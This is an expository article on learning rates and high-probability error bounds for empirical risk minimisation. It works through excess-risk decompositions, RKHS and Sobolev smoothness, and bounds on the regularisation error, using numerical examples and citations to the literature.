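# Learning rates and high-probability error bounds for empirical risk minimisation

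## The learning problem, excess risk and rates that hold with confidence

Empirical risk minimisation is a way of learning from examples by choosing, from a fixed set of candidate functions, the one with the smallest average error on the data. Fitting a curve by least squares is the oldest case, and maximum likelihood has the same form. The error that matters in use is the error on new data, which is usually somewhat larger than the error on the sample used to choose the function. Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that bounds this error. In a typical bound, with a stated probability, the chosen function's error exceeds the smallest possible error by at most a constant times a negative power of the sample size.

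### The setting

The data are n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each input x is a point in d-dimensional space and each output y is a real number. The pairs come independently from a single probability distribution, which the learner does not know. *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) describes three components: a source of inputs, a "supervisor" that returns an output for each input, possibly at random, and a learning machine that can implement a set of functions. That set is the hypothesis space H. It might contain all straight lines, or all polynomials up to degree five.

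A loss function puts a number on each mistake. For real-valued outputs the usual choice is the squared loss (f(x) − y)². The risk R(f) is the expected loss of f on a fresh pair, and the empirical risk Rₙ(f) is its average loss on the training pairs:

R(f) = E[(f(x) − y)²]

Rₙ(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Computing R(f) requires knowing the distribution, but Rₙ(f) can be computed from the data alone. Empirical risk minimisation therefore uses Rₙ in place of R and returns a function fₙ that minimises Rₙ over H.

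If H is very rich, this function may pass through every data point, noise included. The common remedy is a penalty. The learner minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²

over H, where the norm ‖f‖ measures how complicated f is and the regularisation parameter λ > 0 sets the price of complication. A tiny λ gives back nearly the plain method. A huge λ forces f towards zero whatever the data.

### Why part of the risk is out of reach

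Let f*(x) be the mean of y among pairs with input x. This is the regression function. For squared loss, every predictor f satisfies

R(f) = E[(f(x) − f*(x))²] + σ², where σ² = E[(y − f*(x))²].

To prove the identity, we write f(x) − y as (f(x) − f*(x)) + (f*(x) − y) and expand the square. The two squared terms give the two terms on the right, leaving the cross-term 2(f(x) − f*(x))(f*(x) − y). For fixed x, the first bracket is constant and the second averages to zero, because f*(x) is the mean of y at that x. The cross-term therefore averages to zero at every x, and hence overall. Cucker and Smale (2001), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Learning*, begin their theory with this identity, and most of what follows depends on it.

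The noise variance σ² is the same for every predictor f, and the first term is zero when f = f*. Hence f* has the smallest possible risk, and the excess risk R(f) − R(f*) is the squared L2 distance between f and f* under the input distribution. Suppose outputs scatter around f* with standard deviation 0.5, so that σ² = 0.25. A predictor with risk 0.29 then has excess risk 0.04, so it typically differs from f* by about 0.2. More data can reduce the excess risk, but reducing the noise variance requires changing the problem, for example by measuring an extra input.

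*A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) defines excess risk by subtracting the smallest risk within H instead of the smallest risk of any function. The two definitions agree when H contains f*, and otherwise differ by a fixed amount, the approximation error.

### What a bound with confidence means

The predictor fₙ depends on the sample, so its excess risk is itself a random quantity. A typical theorem reads: with probability at least 1 − δ,

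R(fₙ) − R(f*) ≤ C log(2/δ) n^(−a).

The probability is over the draw of the training sample. If 1,000 laboratories each collected their own n pairs and ran the same algorithm, then with δ = 0.01, on average at least 990 of them would get a predictor that satisfies the inequality. The others would have unlucky samples and no way of knowing it. The theorem bounds the excess risk, which is an average over new inputs, so it does not guarantee the quality of any single prediction.

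The exponent a is the learning rate. Halving the bound takes twice the data when a = 1, four times the data when a = 1/2, and sixteen times when a = 1/4. The bound is much less sensitive to δ, the allowed probability of failure. Reducing δ from 1/20 to one in a million raises log(2/δ) from 3.7 to 14.5, so the bound grows by a factor of slightly under four.

The constant C may depend on anything that does not change with n or δ, such as a limit M on the size of the errors, the noise level, the norm of f*, the size of H, or the input dimension d. The same C must work for every distribution in a stated class, because a constant specific to one unknown distribution would be useless. However, C can grow exponentially with d, and a bound with a good exponent can then be vacuous at any realistic sample size.

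Even explicit constants tend to be large. Cucker and Smale prove that, for a convex H on which |f(x) − y| never exceeds M, a sample of size

(288M²/ε) × [log N + log(1/δ)]

brings fₙ within ε of the smallest risk in H, where N is a covering number, a count of how many small balls it takes to cover H. With M = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the log(1/δ) term alone asks for about 86,000 examples, before the size of H enters at all. For Sobolev spaces their bound also contains a constant over which, they write, they "have lost control". Few people would plan an experiment with such numbers. The exponent is the informative part of these theorems, along with the way the bound depends on δ.

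### Confidence compared with an average

A weaker kind of theorem shows only that the excess risk, averaged over all possible samples, is at most A n^(−a) for some constant A. The inequality above implies such a bound if it holds for every δ with the same C and the same algorithm. Integrating log(2/δ) over δ from 0 to 1 then gives an average of at most C(1 + log 2) n^(−a), or about 1.7 C n^(−a).

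In the other direction, a bound on the average generally gives a much weaker high-probability bound. The general tool is Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. It turns the average bound into A n^(−a)/δ, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. At δ = one in a million, the extra factor is a million, compared with 14.5 for the logarithmic factor.

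*The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) shows that this loss can be real, and not just an artefact of a crude inequality, even when the loss function cannot exceed 1. The algorithm in the title is a classical method for two-class problems. When some function in H labels the data perfectly, the algorithm's average error is at most V/(n + 1), where V is the VC dimension, a measure of the size of H. This bound has the best possible order. Manfred Warmuth had conjectured that the method is also optimal at high confidence.

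In the counterexample, H contains the functions on the integers that equal 1 at no more than one point, so V = 1. Inputs are uniform on 2n integers, and the true label is always 0. The algorithm can break ties in different ways, and Aden-Ali and colleagues choose a way that concentrates the mistakes. With probability at least 1/(2n + 1) over the training sample, the classifier is wrong at every point it has not seen, which is half the domain. With n = 1,000, the average error stays of order 1/1,000, but roughly one sample in 2,000 yields a classifier no better than random guessing. Empirical risk minimisation has a better guarantee in this setting, despite an extra logarithm in the first term of its bound. Up to a constant, its error is at most (V/n) log(n/V) + (1/n) log(1/δ), which is about 0.015 for the same n and δ = 1/2,000.

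The logarithm in δ also matters when a learner compares several predictors. Suppose someone fits a predictor at each of 100 values of λ and wants all 100 bounds to hold at once. It is enough to apply each bound with failure probability δ/100, because the failure probabilities then add up to at most δ. The factor log(2/δ) becomes log(200/δ), which at δ = 0.05 rises from 3.7 to 8.3. With Markov's inequality, the same step multiplies the bound by 100. Van der Laan makes this point against a third kind of statement, common in statistics, that the excess risk is "O_p(n^(−a))". That notation means that a constant and a minimum sample size exist for each δ, but it doesn't limit how fast either grows as δ shrinks.

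### Two meanings of "learning rate"

In statistical learning theory, "learning rate" means the exponent a, or the whole expression n^(−a), and it follows from the algorithm and the class of distributions. Fischer and Steinwart (2017) use the term in this sense in *Sobolev Norm Learning Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithms*. In neural network training, the same term means the step size of gradient descent, a number the engineer chooses and the optimiser multiplies each gradient by before updating the parameters. The bounds above apply to the exact minimiser fₙ, however a computer finds it, so no step size appears in them.

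### Kernels, roughness and counting derivatives

The largest possible value of a depends mainly on how smooth f* is. The penalty λ‖f‖² also needs a norm that grows when f is rough, and reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces (RKHSs) provide such norms.

A kernel k(x, x′) is a symmetric function of two inputs, loosely a measure of their similarity, for which every matrix with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ) is positive semidefinite. Each kernel has exactly one RKHS, a space of functions whose inner product satisfies f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ √k(x, x). Two functions that are close in the norm are therefore close at every point, which means that evaluation is continuous. The ordinary L2 norm lacks this property. For example, a spike of height 1 and width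 0.0001 has an L2 norm of only 0.01. Since the data are noisy values of f* at points, a norm that is barely affected by such spikes does little to prevent overfitting.

For a concrete case, take k(x, x′) = min(x, x′) on the interval [0, 1]. Its RKHS contains the functions with f(0) = 0 and a finite value of

‖f‖² = ∫₀¹ f′(u)² du.

*The Positive-Definite Completion Problem* (2023) includes this space as an example of recovering a kernel from a norm. The kernel is min(u, x). As a function of u, it rises with slope 1 until u = x and is flat afterwards, so its inner product with f is the integral of f′ from 0 to x, which is f(x).

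This norm measures steepness. The functions sin(2πu) and sin(20πu) have the same mean square, 1/2, but their squared norms are about 20 and 1,974. The penalty on the second is a hundred times larger, so rapid wiggles enter the solution only if they improve the fit a great deal. The penalised problem is easy to solve, although the space has infinitely many dimensions. Cucker and Smale show that the minimiser is a weighted sum of the n functions k(·, xᵢ), with weights that solve n linear equations. For the kernel min(x, x′), the minimiser is a piecewise linear curve that bends only at data points.

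Sobolev smoothness generalises the example by counting derivatives. A function has Sobolev smoothness s, for a whole number s, if all its partial derivatives up to order s exist and have finite square integrals. The squared Sobolev norm is the sum of those integrals. The derivatives need only exist in a weak sense, which allows isolated kinks. The function |u − 1/2| has smoothness 1, because its slope is −1 below 1/2 and +1 above it, but it does not have smoothness 2, because the slope jumps. The Fourier transform can be used to extend the definition to fractional s.

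Many popular kernels have a place on this scale. For the Laplace kernel exp(−|x − x′|/h) in one dimension, Kanagawa and colleagues give s = 1. The Matérn kernels, a family with an adjustable smoothness parameter α, have RKHSs that match the Sobolev spaces of order α + d/2. The Gaussian kernel's RKHS contains only infinitely differentiable functions. Choosing a kernel therefore means choosing how much smoothness to assume. A Sobolev space can be an RKHS only when s > d/2, because otherwise evaluation at a point is not continuous, so with ten input variables it needs more than five derivatives.

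### From uniform convergence to approximation theory

The mathematical difficulty is that the learner picks fₙ after seeing the data. The law of large numbers guarantees that Rₙ(f) approaches R(f) when f is fixed in advance, but not when f is chosen for its low empirical risk. If a million people guess 20 coin tosses at random, about one of them will get all 20 right. That person has an empirical risk of zero but still has only a one-half chance of guessing the next toss.

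Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved a law of large numbers that holds for a whole class at once. They had it in draft by July 1966, announced it in 1968 and gave the proofs in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971). Bottou (2013) points out in *In hindsight* that they had already described such a law as "necessary in the construction of learning algorithms" in their three-page note of 1968. Vapnik's later "key theorem" makes this precise by showing that, for bounded losses, empirical risk minimisation converges to the smallest risk in H if and only if the largest gap R(f) − Rₙ(f) over H tends to zero in probability. Convergence may still be arbitrarily slow, so rates became a separate question.

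This early theory was largely combinatorial, and its hypothesis spaces had no notion of distance between functions. In 2001, Cucker and Smale instead took H to be a compact set of continuous functions, typically a ball of radius R in a Sobolev space or an RKHS. Such a ball has infinite VC dimension, and R replaces the VC dimension as the measure of size. They could then use classical approximation theory to estimate how far f* lies from H, add that estimate to the sampling bound, and prove that a unique R minimises the sum. They gave no comparable estimate in terms of λ for the penalised method, but remarked that one would be useful. Later work on regularised least squares, including Fischer and Steinwart's, supplies such estimates, even for targets outside the hypothesis space.

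## How the excess risk is split into separate errors

A learner can miss f* because H contains no function close to it, or because the learner uses the sample to choose the wrong function from H. More data reduces only the second error. Researchers therefore write the excess risk as the sum of these two errors and bound each with different methods.

### A fixed hypothesis space

Suppose some function f_H has the smallest risk in H. Subtracting and adding R(f_H) gives

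R(fₙ) − R(f*) = [R(fₙ) − R(f_H)] + [R(f_H) − R(f*)].

The sample error is R(fₙ) − R(f_H), which is random because fₙ depends on the sample. The approximation error is R(f_H) − R(f*), which depends only on H and the distribution.

So far this is plain arithmetic, true for any loss and any way of picking fₙ from H. The minimisation matters when one bounds the sample error, which equals

{R(fₙ) − Rₙ(fₙ)} + {Rₙ(fₙ) − Rₙ(f_H)} + {Rₙ(f_H) − R(f_H)}.

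The middle bracket is at most zero, because fₙ minimises Rₙ over H and f_H belongs to H. Each outer bracket is at most the largest gap between risk and empirical risk over H, so the sample error is at most twice that gap. Bottou and Bousquet apply this argument in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* to bounded families with k linear parameters, where the largest gap is on average at most a constant times √(k/n).

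For squared loss, *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) shows that the sample error equals the squared L2 distance between fₙ and f_H when H is a linear space. Moving a fraction t of the way from f_H to fₙ changes the risk by t² times that squared distance, plus some multiple of t. In a linear space t can be negative or positive, so the multiple must be zero, since otherwise a small step in one of the two directions would take the risk below its minimum. Setting t = 1 then gives a sample error equal to the squared distance. If H is only convex and f_H lies on its edge, t cannot be negative. The multiple can then be positive but not negative, so the sample error is at least the squared distance.

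Enlarging H cannot raise the approximation error, because the minimum is then over more functions. It usually raises the sample error, because a larger set contains more functions that fit the noise by chance. For example, let x be uniform on [0, 1], with f*(x) = x, noise variance 0.25 and n = 1,000. Let H contain the functions that are constant on each of k equal bins, so that fₙ takes the average output in each bin. The best function in H has a mean squared distance of 1/(12k²) from f*. Each bin holds about n/k examples, so the variance of its average is about 0.25k/n.

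| Bins k | Approximation error | Average sample error | Average excess risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.0005 | 0.021 |
| 9 | 0.0010 | 0.0023 | 0.0033 |
| 50 | 0.00003 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

Nine bins are the best choice here. With eight times as many examples, the best number roughly doubles. Adding functions typically raises the sample error, but not always, because adding functions that fit badly everywhere would leave fₙ unchanged.

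### A reference function for the penalised method

Let f̂ minimise Rₙ(f) + λ‖f‖² over an RKHS H. The split above fits this method poorly, partly because f_H may not exist. For example, let H be the space of the kernel min(x, x′), which contains only functions with f(0) = 0, and let f* be the constant 1. A function that rises linearly from 0 to 1 on [0, ε] and then stays at 1 has squared distance ε/3 from f* and squared norm 1/ε. Functions in H can therefore get arbitrarily close to f*, with norms that grow without bound, but none of them equals f*.

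Even when f_H exists, the penalty pulls f̂ away from it. A better point of comparison is the function f_λ that minimises R(f) + λ‖f‖² over H. This is the function the algorithm would aim for at the same λ if it knew the whole distribution. Nobody can compute f_λ in practice, but it doesn't depend on the sample, which is what the proof needs. Its excess risk plus its penalty is the regularisation error:

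D(λ) = R(f_λ) − R(f*) + λ‖f_λ‖².

The derivation starts by adding the penalty of f̂, which is never negative:

R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ R(f̂) − R(f*) + λ‖f̂‖².

Next, add and subtract the empirical risks of f̂ and f_λ, the true risk of f_λ, and the penalty of f_λ. The right-hand side becomes

{R(f̂) − Rₙ(f̂)}

+ {[Rₙ(f̂) + λ‖f̂‖²] − [Rₙ(f_λ) + λ‖f_λ‖²]}

+ {Rₙ(f_λ) − R(f_λ)}

+ {R(f_λ) − R(f*) + λ‖f_λ‖²}.

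Everything that the right-hand side did not already contain cancels, so this is still an equality. The second line compares the penalised empirical risks of f̂ and f_λ. It is at most zero, because f̂ minimises that quantity over H and f_λ is in H. Dropping it leaves

R(f̂) − R(f*) + λ‖f̂‖² ≤ S + D(λ),

where the sample error S is {R(f̂) − Rₙ(f̂)} + {Rₙ(f_λ) − R(f_λ)}.

Christmann and Zhou (2014), in *Learning rates for the risk of kernel based quantile regression estimators*, prove the same inequality for convex losses of bounded slope. The argument does not use convexity, and it uses the definition of the algorithm only to drop the second line. Any other function in H could replace f_λ as the reference, but f_λ makes the last line as small as possible. Lin, Rosasco and Zhou (2015), in *Iterative Regularization for Learning with Convex Loss Functions*, mention one alternative, the function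 of smallest risk in a ball of fixed radius.

### Three terms, and when one of them vanishes

D(λ) still mixes the cost of the penalty with the limits of H. To separate them, let R_H be the infimum of the risk over H, the lowest value that risks in H approach, whether or not any function attains it. Then

R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ S + D_H(λ) + A(H), where

D_H(λ) = min over f in H of {R(f) − R_H + λ‖f‖²},

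A(H) = R_H − R(f*).

Here A(H) is the approximation error of H, and D_H(λ) is the regularisation error relative to the best risk in H. They add up to D(λ), because replacing R(f*) by the constant R_H does not change the minimiser.

D_H(λ) always tends to zero with λ. For any ε > 0, some function g in H has risk within ε of R_H, so D_H(λ) is at most ε + λ‖g‖², which is below 2ε once λ is small enough. A(H) depends on neither λ nor n, so if it is positive, changing λ or adding data cannot reduce it. For example, suppose two inputs are independent and uniform on [−1, 1], and f*(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂. Under squared loss, the best sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂ is zero everywhere, and A(H) = 1/9. Christmann and Zhou study additive models like this and measure the risk against the best additive function, so their bounds omit A(H).

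For squared loss, A(H) is zero exactly when functions in H come arbitrarily close to f* in L2. If H is dense in L2, this holds for every square-integrable f*. Lin and colleagues point to "universal" hypothesis spaces, for which the best risk in H equals the best risk of any function. The space of the Gaussian kernel on a bounded closed domain is one example.

A target outside H therefore need not cause any approximation error. In the example with f* = 1 and the kernel min(x, x′), A(H) = 0 if x is uniform on [0, 1]. Solving the minimisation exactly gives D(λ) = √λ tanh(1/√λ), which is about 0.1 at λ = 0.01. For small λ this is close to √λ, whereas D(λ) is at most λ‖f*‖² for a target inside H. The misspecification in the example therefore slows the decay of D(λ), but D(λ) still tends to zero as λ does.

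### The fixed function and the chosen one

Of the two brackets in S, Rₙ(f_λ) − R(f_λ) is much easier to bound. Since f_λ does not depend on the sample, a standard inequality for averages of independent terms applies. The other bracket is harder because the algorithm picks f̂ partly for its low empirical risk, which usually makes Rₙ(f̂) lower than R(f̂).

In the example with 50 bins, the fitted function has an average empirical risk of about 0.238 and an average true risk of about 0.263, a gap of 0.025. For a fixed function close to f*, the gap averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.011 if the noise is Gaussian.

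The usual remedy is to bound the gap for all functions in some set that is sure to contain f̂. The penalty supplies the set. The zero function is in H, so if |y| never exceeds M,

λ‖f̂‖² ≤ Rₙ(f̂) + λ‖f̂‖² ≤ Rₙ(0) ≤ M².

Hence f̂ lies in a ball of radius M/√λ. Lowering λ from 0.01 to 0.0001 expands that ball from radius 10M to 100M, while D(λ) falls. Thus λ has the same role as the number of bins had earlier. Conversely, Bottou and Bousquet point out that minimising Rₙ under a limit on the norm gives the penalised solution for a suitable λ.

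There is a further refinement that costs nothing. Adding and subtracting the true and empirical risks of f* turns S into

{[R(f̂) − R(f*)] − [Rₙ(f̂) − Rₙ(f*)]} + {[Rₙ(f_λ) − Rₙ(f*)] − [R(f_λ) − R(f*)]}.

Lin and colleagues recentre the sample error in this way to get sharper concentration. The same noise in the outputs affects the losses of both f_λ and f*, so most of it cancels in the difference between them. For the best function with nine bins, recentring cuts the standard deviation of the gap from about 0.011 to about 0.001. Without recentring, the random error in a single average would exceed the excess risk of 0.0033.

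### The same words for different quantities

The names of these terms vary between papers, which can cause mistakes when comparing theorems. Cucker and Smale use "approximation error" for R(f_H), which includes the noise variance and so stays positive even when f* is in H. Christmann and Zhou, like Lin and colleagues, use it for D(λ), which depends on λ and includes a penalty. A statement that "the approximation error is of order λ^β" is about D(λ) and would make no sense for A(H). Many authors call the sample error the "estimation error".

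Another habit is to call the approximation error "bias" and the sample error "variance", as the survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) does. The bias-variance decomposition is in fact a different identity. Let f̄(x) be the average of f̂(x) over all possible training samples. For squared loss, the average excess risk equals

E[(f̄(x) − f*(x))²] + E[(f̂(x) − f̄(x))²],

where the first term is the (squared) bias and the second is the variance. The comparison runs through f̄, the average fit, instead of f_H, the best fit. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) describes the two splits as qualitatively similar but not the same.

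Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, work out the exact relation. For a method that minimises the empirical risk,

bias = approximation error + [R(f̄) − R(f_H)],

variance = average of [R(fₙ) − R(f̄)].

The average sample error therefore contributes to both. The two splits coincide when f̄ = f_H, which Brown and Ali say happens in ordinary least squares. With random inputs and a curved f*, least squares has a small bias of its own, so the match is only approximate. In ridge regression, the penalised form of least squares, the penalty shifts the average fit away from f_H, which adds to the bias.

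R(f̄) − R(f_H) can be negative, because f̄ need not belong to H. Brown and Ali illustrate this with regression stumps, which take one value below a threshold and another above it. One stump jumps from 6.1 to 9 at x = 1.6, and another from 7 to 9.8 at x = 2.1. Their average has three levels, so it is not a stump, and it can fit better than any stump. In an experiment with regression trees, Brown and Ali found that the bias fell to zero beyond depth six although the approximation error was still positive, so a bias of zero is poor evidence that H is large enough. For squared loss and a convex H, such as a ball in an RKHS, f̄ stays in H and the difference cannot be negative.

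The split through f_λ is more useful than bias and variance for bounds with confidence 1 − δ because it holds for every sample. Bias and variance are averages over samples, so they contain no information about unlucky ones.

### Optimisation error and hypothesis error

The proof dropped one bracket because f̂ was an exact minimiser and the space it was chosen from contained f_λ. Either condition can fail, and each failure adds an error term.

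Optimisation algorithms usually stop before reaching the minimum. Suppose the returned function f̃ satisfies Rₙ(f̃) ≤ Rₙ(fₙ) + ρ for some tolerance ρ. Bottou and Bousquet extend the two-term split with an optimisation error, the average of R(f̃) − R(fₙ). In the proof, the bracket that was at most zero is now at most ρ. For k linear parameters, their bound on the sample and optimisation errors together is a constant times ρ + √(k/n). With k = 100 and n = 1,000,000, the square root is 0.01, so reducing ρ to 10⁻¹⁰ would hardly improve the bound.

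The best algorithm can change when computing time is scarcer than data. Gradient descent needs about log(1/ρ) steps to reach an optimisation error of ρ, but each step reads all n examples. Stochastic gradient descent reads one random example per step and needs about 1/ρ steps, however large n is. If the sample error falls like n^(−1/2), Bottou and Bousquet find that the time to bring the sample and optimisation errors down to ε grows like 1/ε² for gradient descent, up to logarithms, and like 1/ε for the stochastic method. The stochastic method therefore reaches a small ε sooner, even though it needs more steps to reduce the optimisation error.

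Lin and colleagues drop the penalty and run T steps of subgradient descent, a version of gradient descent that works even where the loss is not differentiable. They still use f_λ to split the excess risk, but λ appears only in the proof. The computational error is Rₙ(f_T) − Rₙ(f_λ), and running more steps helps to reduce it. However, the norm of the iterate can grow with the number of steps. With suitably scaled step sizes proportional to t^(−1/2), the norm is at most t^(1/4) after t steps. Stopping later therefore allows a larger sample error, which is why early stopping can regularise.

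The other condition fails when the hypothesis space depends on the sample. Some methods search only among the sums Σᵢ aᵢk(xᵢ, ·) over the training inputs and penalise the coefficients, for instance by λ Σᵢ|aᵢ|, which tends to set many of them to zero. A reference function built from the distribution is generally not such a sum, so the algorithm's minimum can be above the reference function's value. Wu and Zhou (2008), in *Learning with sample dependent hypothesis spaces*, attribute this difficulty to the lack of a proper notion of approximation error for a space that changes with the data, and propose working in a larger function class. This adds a term called the hypothesis error, which equals the algorithm's penalised empirical risk minus that of the reference function under its own penalty.

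Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2013), in *Learning rates of l^q coefficient regularization learning with Gaussian kernel*, use such a split with a reference function f₀ in the Gaussian RKHS and the penalty ‖f₀‖²/n. To bound the hypothesis error, let g minimise Rₙ(f) + ‖f‖²/n over the whole RKHS. This g is a sum over the training inputs, so the algorithm's penalised risk is no larger than that of g. With the penalty ‖f‖²/n instead, the penalised risk of g is no larger than that of f₀. The hypothesis error is therefore at most λ Σᵢ|aᵢ|, where the aᵢ are the coefficients of g. These equal the residuals yᵢ − g(xᵢ), so their absolute values add up to at most nM. With the paper's choice of λ = M²n^(−5/2), the hypothesis error is of order n^(−3/2), which is smaller than the other terms in the bound.

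## Approximation and regularisation error: the part that does not depend on the sample

The regularisation error D(λ) is deterministic. It depends on the target f*, the kernel, the input distribution and λ, so collecting more examples at the same λ does not change it. Bounding it is a problem in approximation theory, where we ask how closely a function of moderate norm can approximate f*. For squared loss in an RKHS, a change of coordinates splits this problem into many one-variable problems, each solvable by hand.

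### Coordinates from the kernel

The integral operator L of a kernel k turns a function g into an average of g weighted by similarity:

(Lg)(x) = E[k(x, X) g(X)],

where X is a random input. For a continuous kernel on a closed, bounded domain, the spectral theorem supplies eigenfunctions e₁, e₂, … and eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 with Leᵢ = μᵢeᵢ. The eigenfunctions are orthonormal, meaning that E[eᵢ(X)eⱼ(X)] is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. By Mercer's theorem, which Cucker and Smale use throughout their chapter on algorithms,

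k(x, x′) = Σᵢ μᵢ eᵢ(x) eᵢ(x′).

Setting x′ = x and averaging over the inputs shows that the eigenvalues sum to E[k(X, X)]. Since the μᵢ are in decreasing order, μᵢ is at most E[k(X, X)]/i.

For the kernel min(x, x′) with inputs uniform on [0, 1], the eigenfunctions are √2 sin((i − 1/2)πx) and the eigenvalues are 1/((i − 1/2)²π²), which begin 0.405, 0.045, 0.016. Eigenfunctions that oscillate faster have smaller eigenvalues, as is the case for most kernels in common use.

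Suppose that H is dense in L2, so that the approximation error A(H) is zero and the eigenfunctions span L2. The target then has an expansion f* = Σᵢ aᵢeᵢ. Its squared L2 norm is Σᵢ aᵢ², and its squared RKHS norm is Σᵢ aᵢ²/μᵢ, which is infinite if f* lies outside H. The source condition with exponent β interpolates between the two. It requires

B² = Σᵢ aᵢ²/μᵢ^β

to be finite. Every square-integrable target satisfies it with β = 0, and β = 1 means that f* belongs to the RKHS. A larger β demands that the coefficients shrink faster than the eigenvalues do. The RKHS depends only on the kernel, but the eigenfunctions also depend on where the inputs fall, so β describes the target, the kernel and the input distribution together.

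For the kernel min(x, x′), the constant target f* = 1 has coefficients aᵢ = √(2μᵢ). Each term of its squared RKHS norm equals 2, so the sum diverges and f* lies outside the RKHS. The source sum, 2Σᵢ μᵢ^(1−β), is finite exactly when β < 1/2.

### Solving for D(λ)

Write a candidate function as f = Σᵢ bᵢeᵢ. Its excess risk plus penalty is

Σᵢ [(bᵢ − aᵢ)² + λbᵢ²/μᵢ].

Each bᵢ appears in only one term, so it is enough to minimise the terms separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives the coefficients of f_λ:

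bᵢ = aᵢ μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ).

The penalty leaves a coefficient almost unchanged where μᵢ is much larger than λ and nearly deletes it where μᵢ is much smaller. Substituting back gives two formulas:

D(λ) = Σᵢ aᵢ² λ/(μᵢ + λ),

‖f_λ − f*‖₂² = Σᵢ aᵢ² [λ/(μᵢ + λ)]²,

where ‖·‖₂ is the L2 norm.

The upper bounds take one line each. The fraction λ/(μᵢ + λ) is at most 1 and at most λ/μᵢ. A number that is below both 1 and u is also below u^β for any β between 0 and 1. Hence

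D(λ) ≤ λ^β B² for 0 ≤ β ≤ 1.

The squared fraction is at most 1 and at most (λ/μᵢ)², so the same argument works up to β = 2:

‖f_λ − f*‖₂² ≤ λ^β B² for 0 ≤ β ≤ 2.

Cucker and Smale prove the first inequality by calculus, and Fischer and Steinwart prove the second along with versions for stronger norms.

Neither range can be extended. Since no eigenvalue exceeds μ₁, D(λ) is at least ‖f*‖₂² λ/(μ₁ + λ), so unless f* is zero, D(λ) cannot fall faster than λ, however smooth the target is. The squared distance likewise cannot fall faster than λ².

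For a numerical example, take eigenvalues μᵢ = 1/i² and three targets of increasing smoothness.

| Coefficients of f* | Source condition holds for | D(0.01) | D(0.0001) | Squared distance, λ = 0.01 | Squared distance, λ = 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| aᵢ = 1/i | β < 1/2 | 0.152 | 0.0157 | 0.0785 | 0.00785 |
| aᵢ = 1/i² | β < 3/2 | 0.0149 | 0.000163 | 0.000735 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| a₁ = 1, the rest 0 | every β | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.000098 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

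When λ is divided by 100, D(λ) and the squared distance both fall by a factor of about 10 for the roughest target, as expected from λ^(1/2). For the middle target, D(λ) falls by a factor of 92 and the squared distance by a factor of 942, close to the 1,000 expected from λ^(3/2). The last target is an eigenfunction, the easiest function for this kernel, but D(λ) falls only by a factor of 99 and the squared distance by a factor of about 9,800.

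The two columns differ because D(λ) includes the penalty λ‖f_λ‖². When f* is in H, this penalty is close to λ‖f*‖² for small λ, even if the distance from f_λ to f* is much smaller. A bound of the form S + D(λ) therefore does not improve with smoothness beyond β = 1. Fischer and Steinwart instead bound the distance from f̂ to f_λ and add the distance from f_λ to f*, so their theorem covers β up to 2.

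The rate stops improving at β = 2 because the penalty shrinks every coefficient, and even the first loses a fraction λ/(μ₁ + λ) of its size. A method that kept every coefficient with μᵢ ≥ λ intact and dropped the others would have a squared error equal to the sum of aᵢ² over the dropped terms, which is at most λ^β B² for every β. Smale and Zhou (2003) approximate with projections of this kind in *Estimating the Approximation Error in Learning Theory*. According to a saturation result cited in *On the Optimality of Misspecified Kernel Ridge Regression* (2023), the limit also holds for the penalised method fitted to data.

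### Penalties, balls and the K-functional

Approximation theorists had studied almost the same quantity as D(λ) since the 1960s. Jaak Peetre's K-functional, in the present notation, is

K(f*, √λ) = inf over f in H of {‖f − f*‖₂ + √λ‖f‖}.

The K-functional K(f*, √λ) adds norms where D(λ) adds their squares. Because u² + v² ≤ (u + v)² ≤ 2(u² + v²) for non-negative u and v, D(λ) lies between K²/2 and K². Interpolation theory uses K to construct spaces between H and L2. For each θ between 0 and 1, one of these spaces consists of the functions f* for which K(f*, √λ) is at most a constant times λ^(θ/2). So f* belongs to this space exactly when D(λ) falls at least as fast as λ^θ.

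This equivalence shows that the source condition is slightly stronger than necessary. For f* = 1 and the kernel min(x, x′), the earlier exact formula gives D(λ) ≤ √λ, so the target belongs to the interpolation space with θ = 1/2. The source sum at β = 1/2 still diverges, but only logarithmically, and the difference does not affect the exponent.

Some methods limit the norm directly, by minimising over the ball ‖f‖ ≤ R. If f* is in H, the approximation error becomes zero as soon as R reaches ‖f*‖. If f* is outside H, the best function in the ball has norm exactly R, and by the method of Lagrange multipliers it equals f_λ for some λ. The penalty at that λ is λR², which gives two inequalities:

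λR² ≤ D(λ) ≤ λ^β B²,

‖f_λ − f*‖₂² = D(λ) − λR² ≤ λ^β B².

The first line implies λ ≤ (B/R)^(2/(1−β)). Inserting this into the second gives the bound of Cucker and Smale for 0 < β < 1:

min over ‖f‖ ≤ R of ‖f − f*‖₂² ≤ B^(2/(1−β)) R^(−2β/(1−β)).

The exponent of R depends strongly on β. At β = 0.9 it is −18, so a ball 4% larger halves the bound. At β = 1/2 it is −2, and at β = 0.1 it is −0.22, so halving the bound takes a ball about 23 times as large. Smale and Zhou prove a converse, that if the distance falls polynomially in R, the target must lie in the corresponding interpolation space. A polynomial rate therefore indicates how smooth the target is relative to the kernel.

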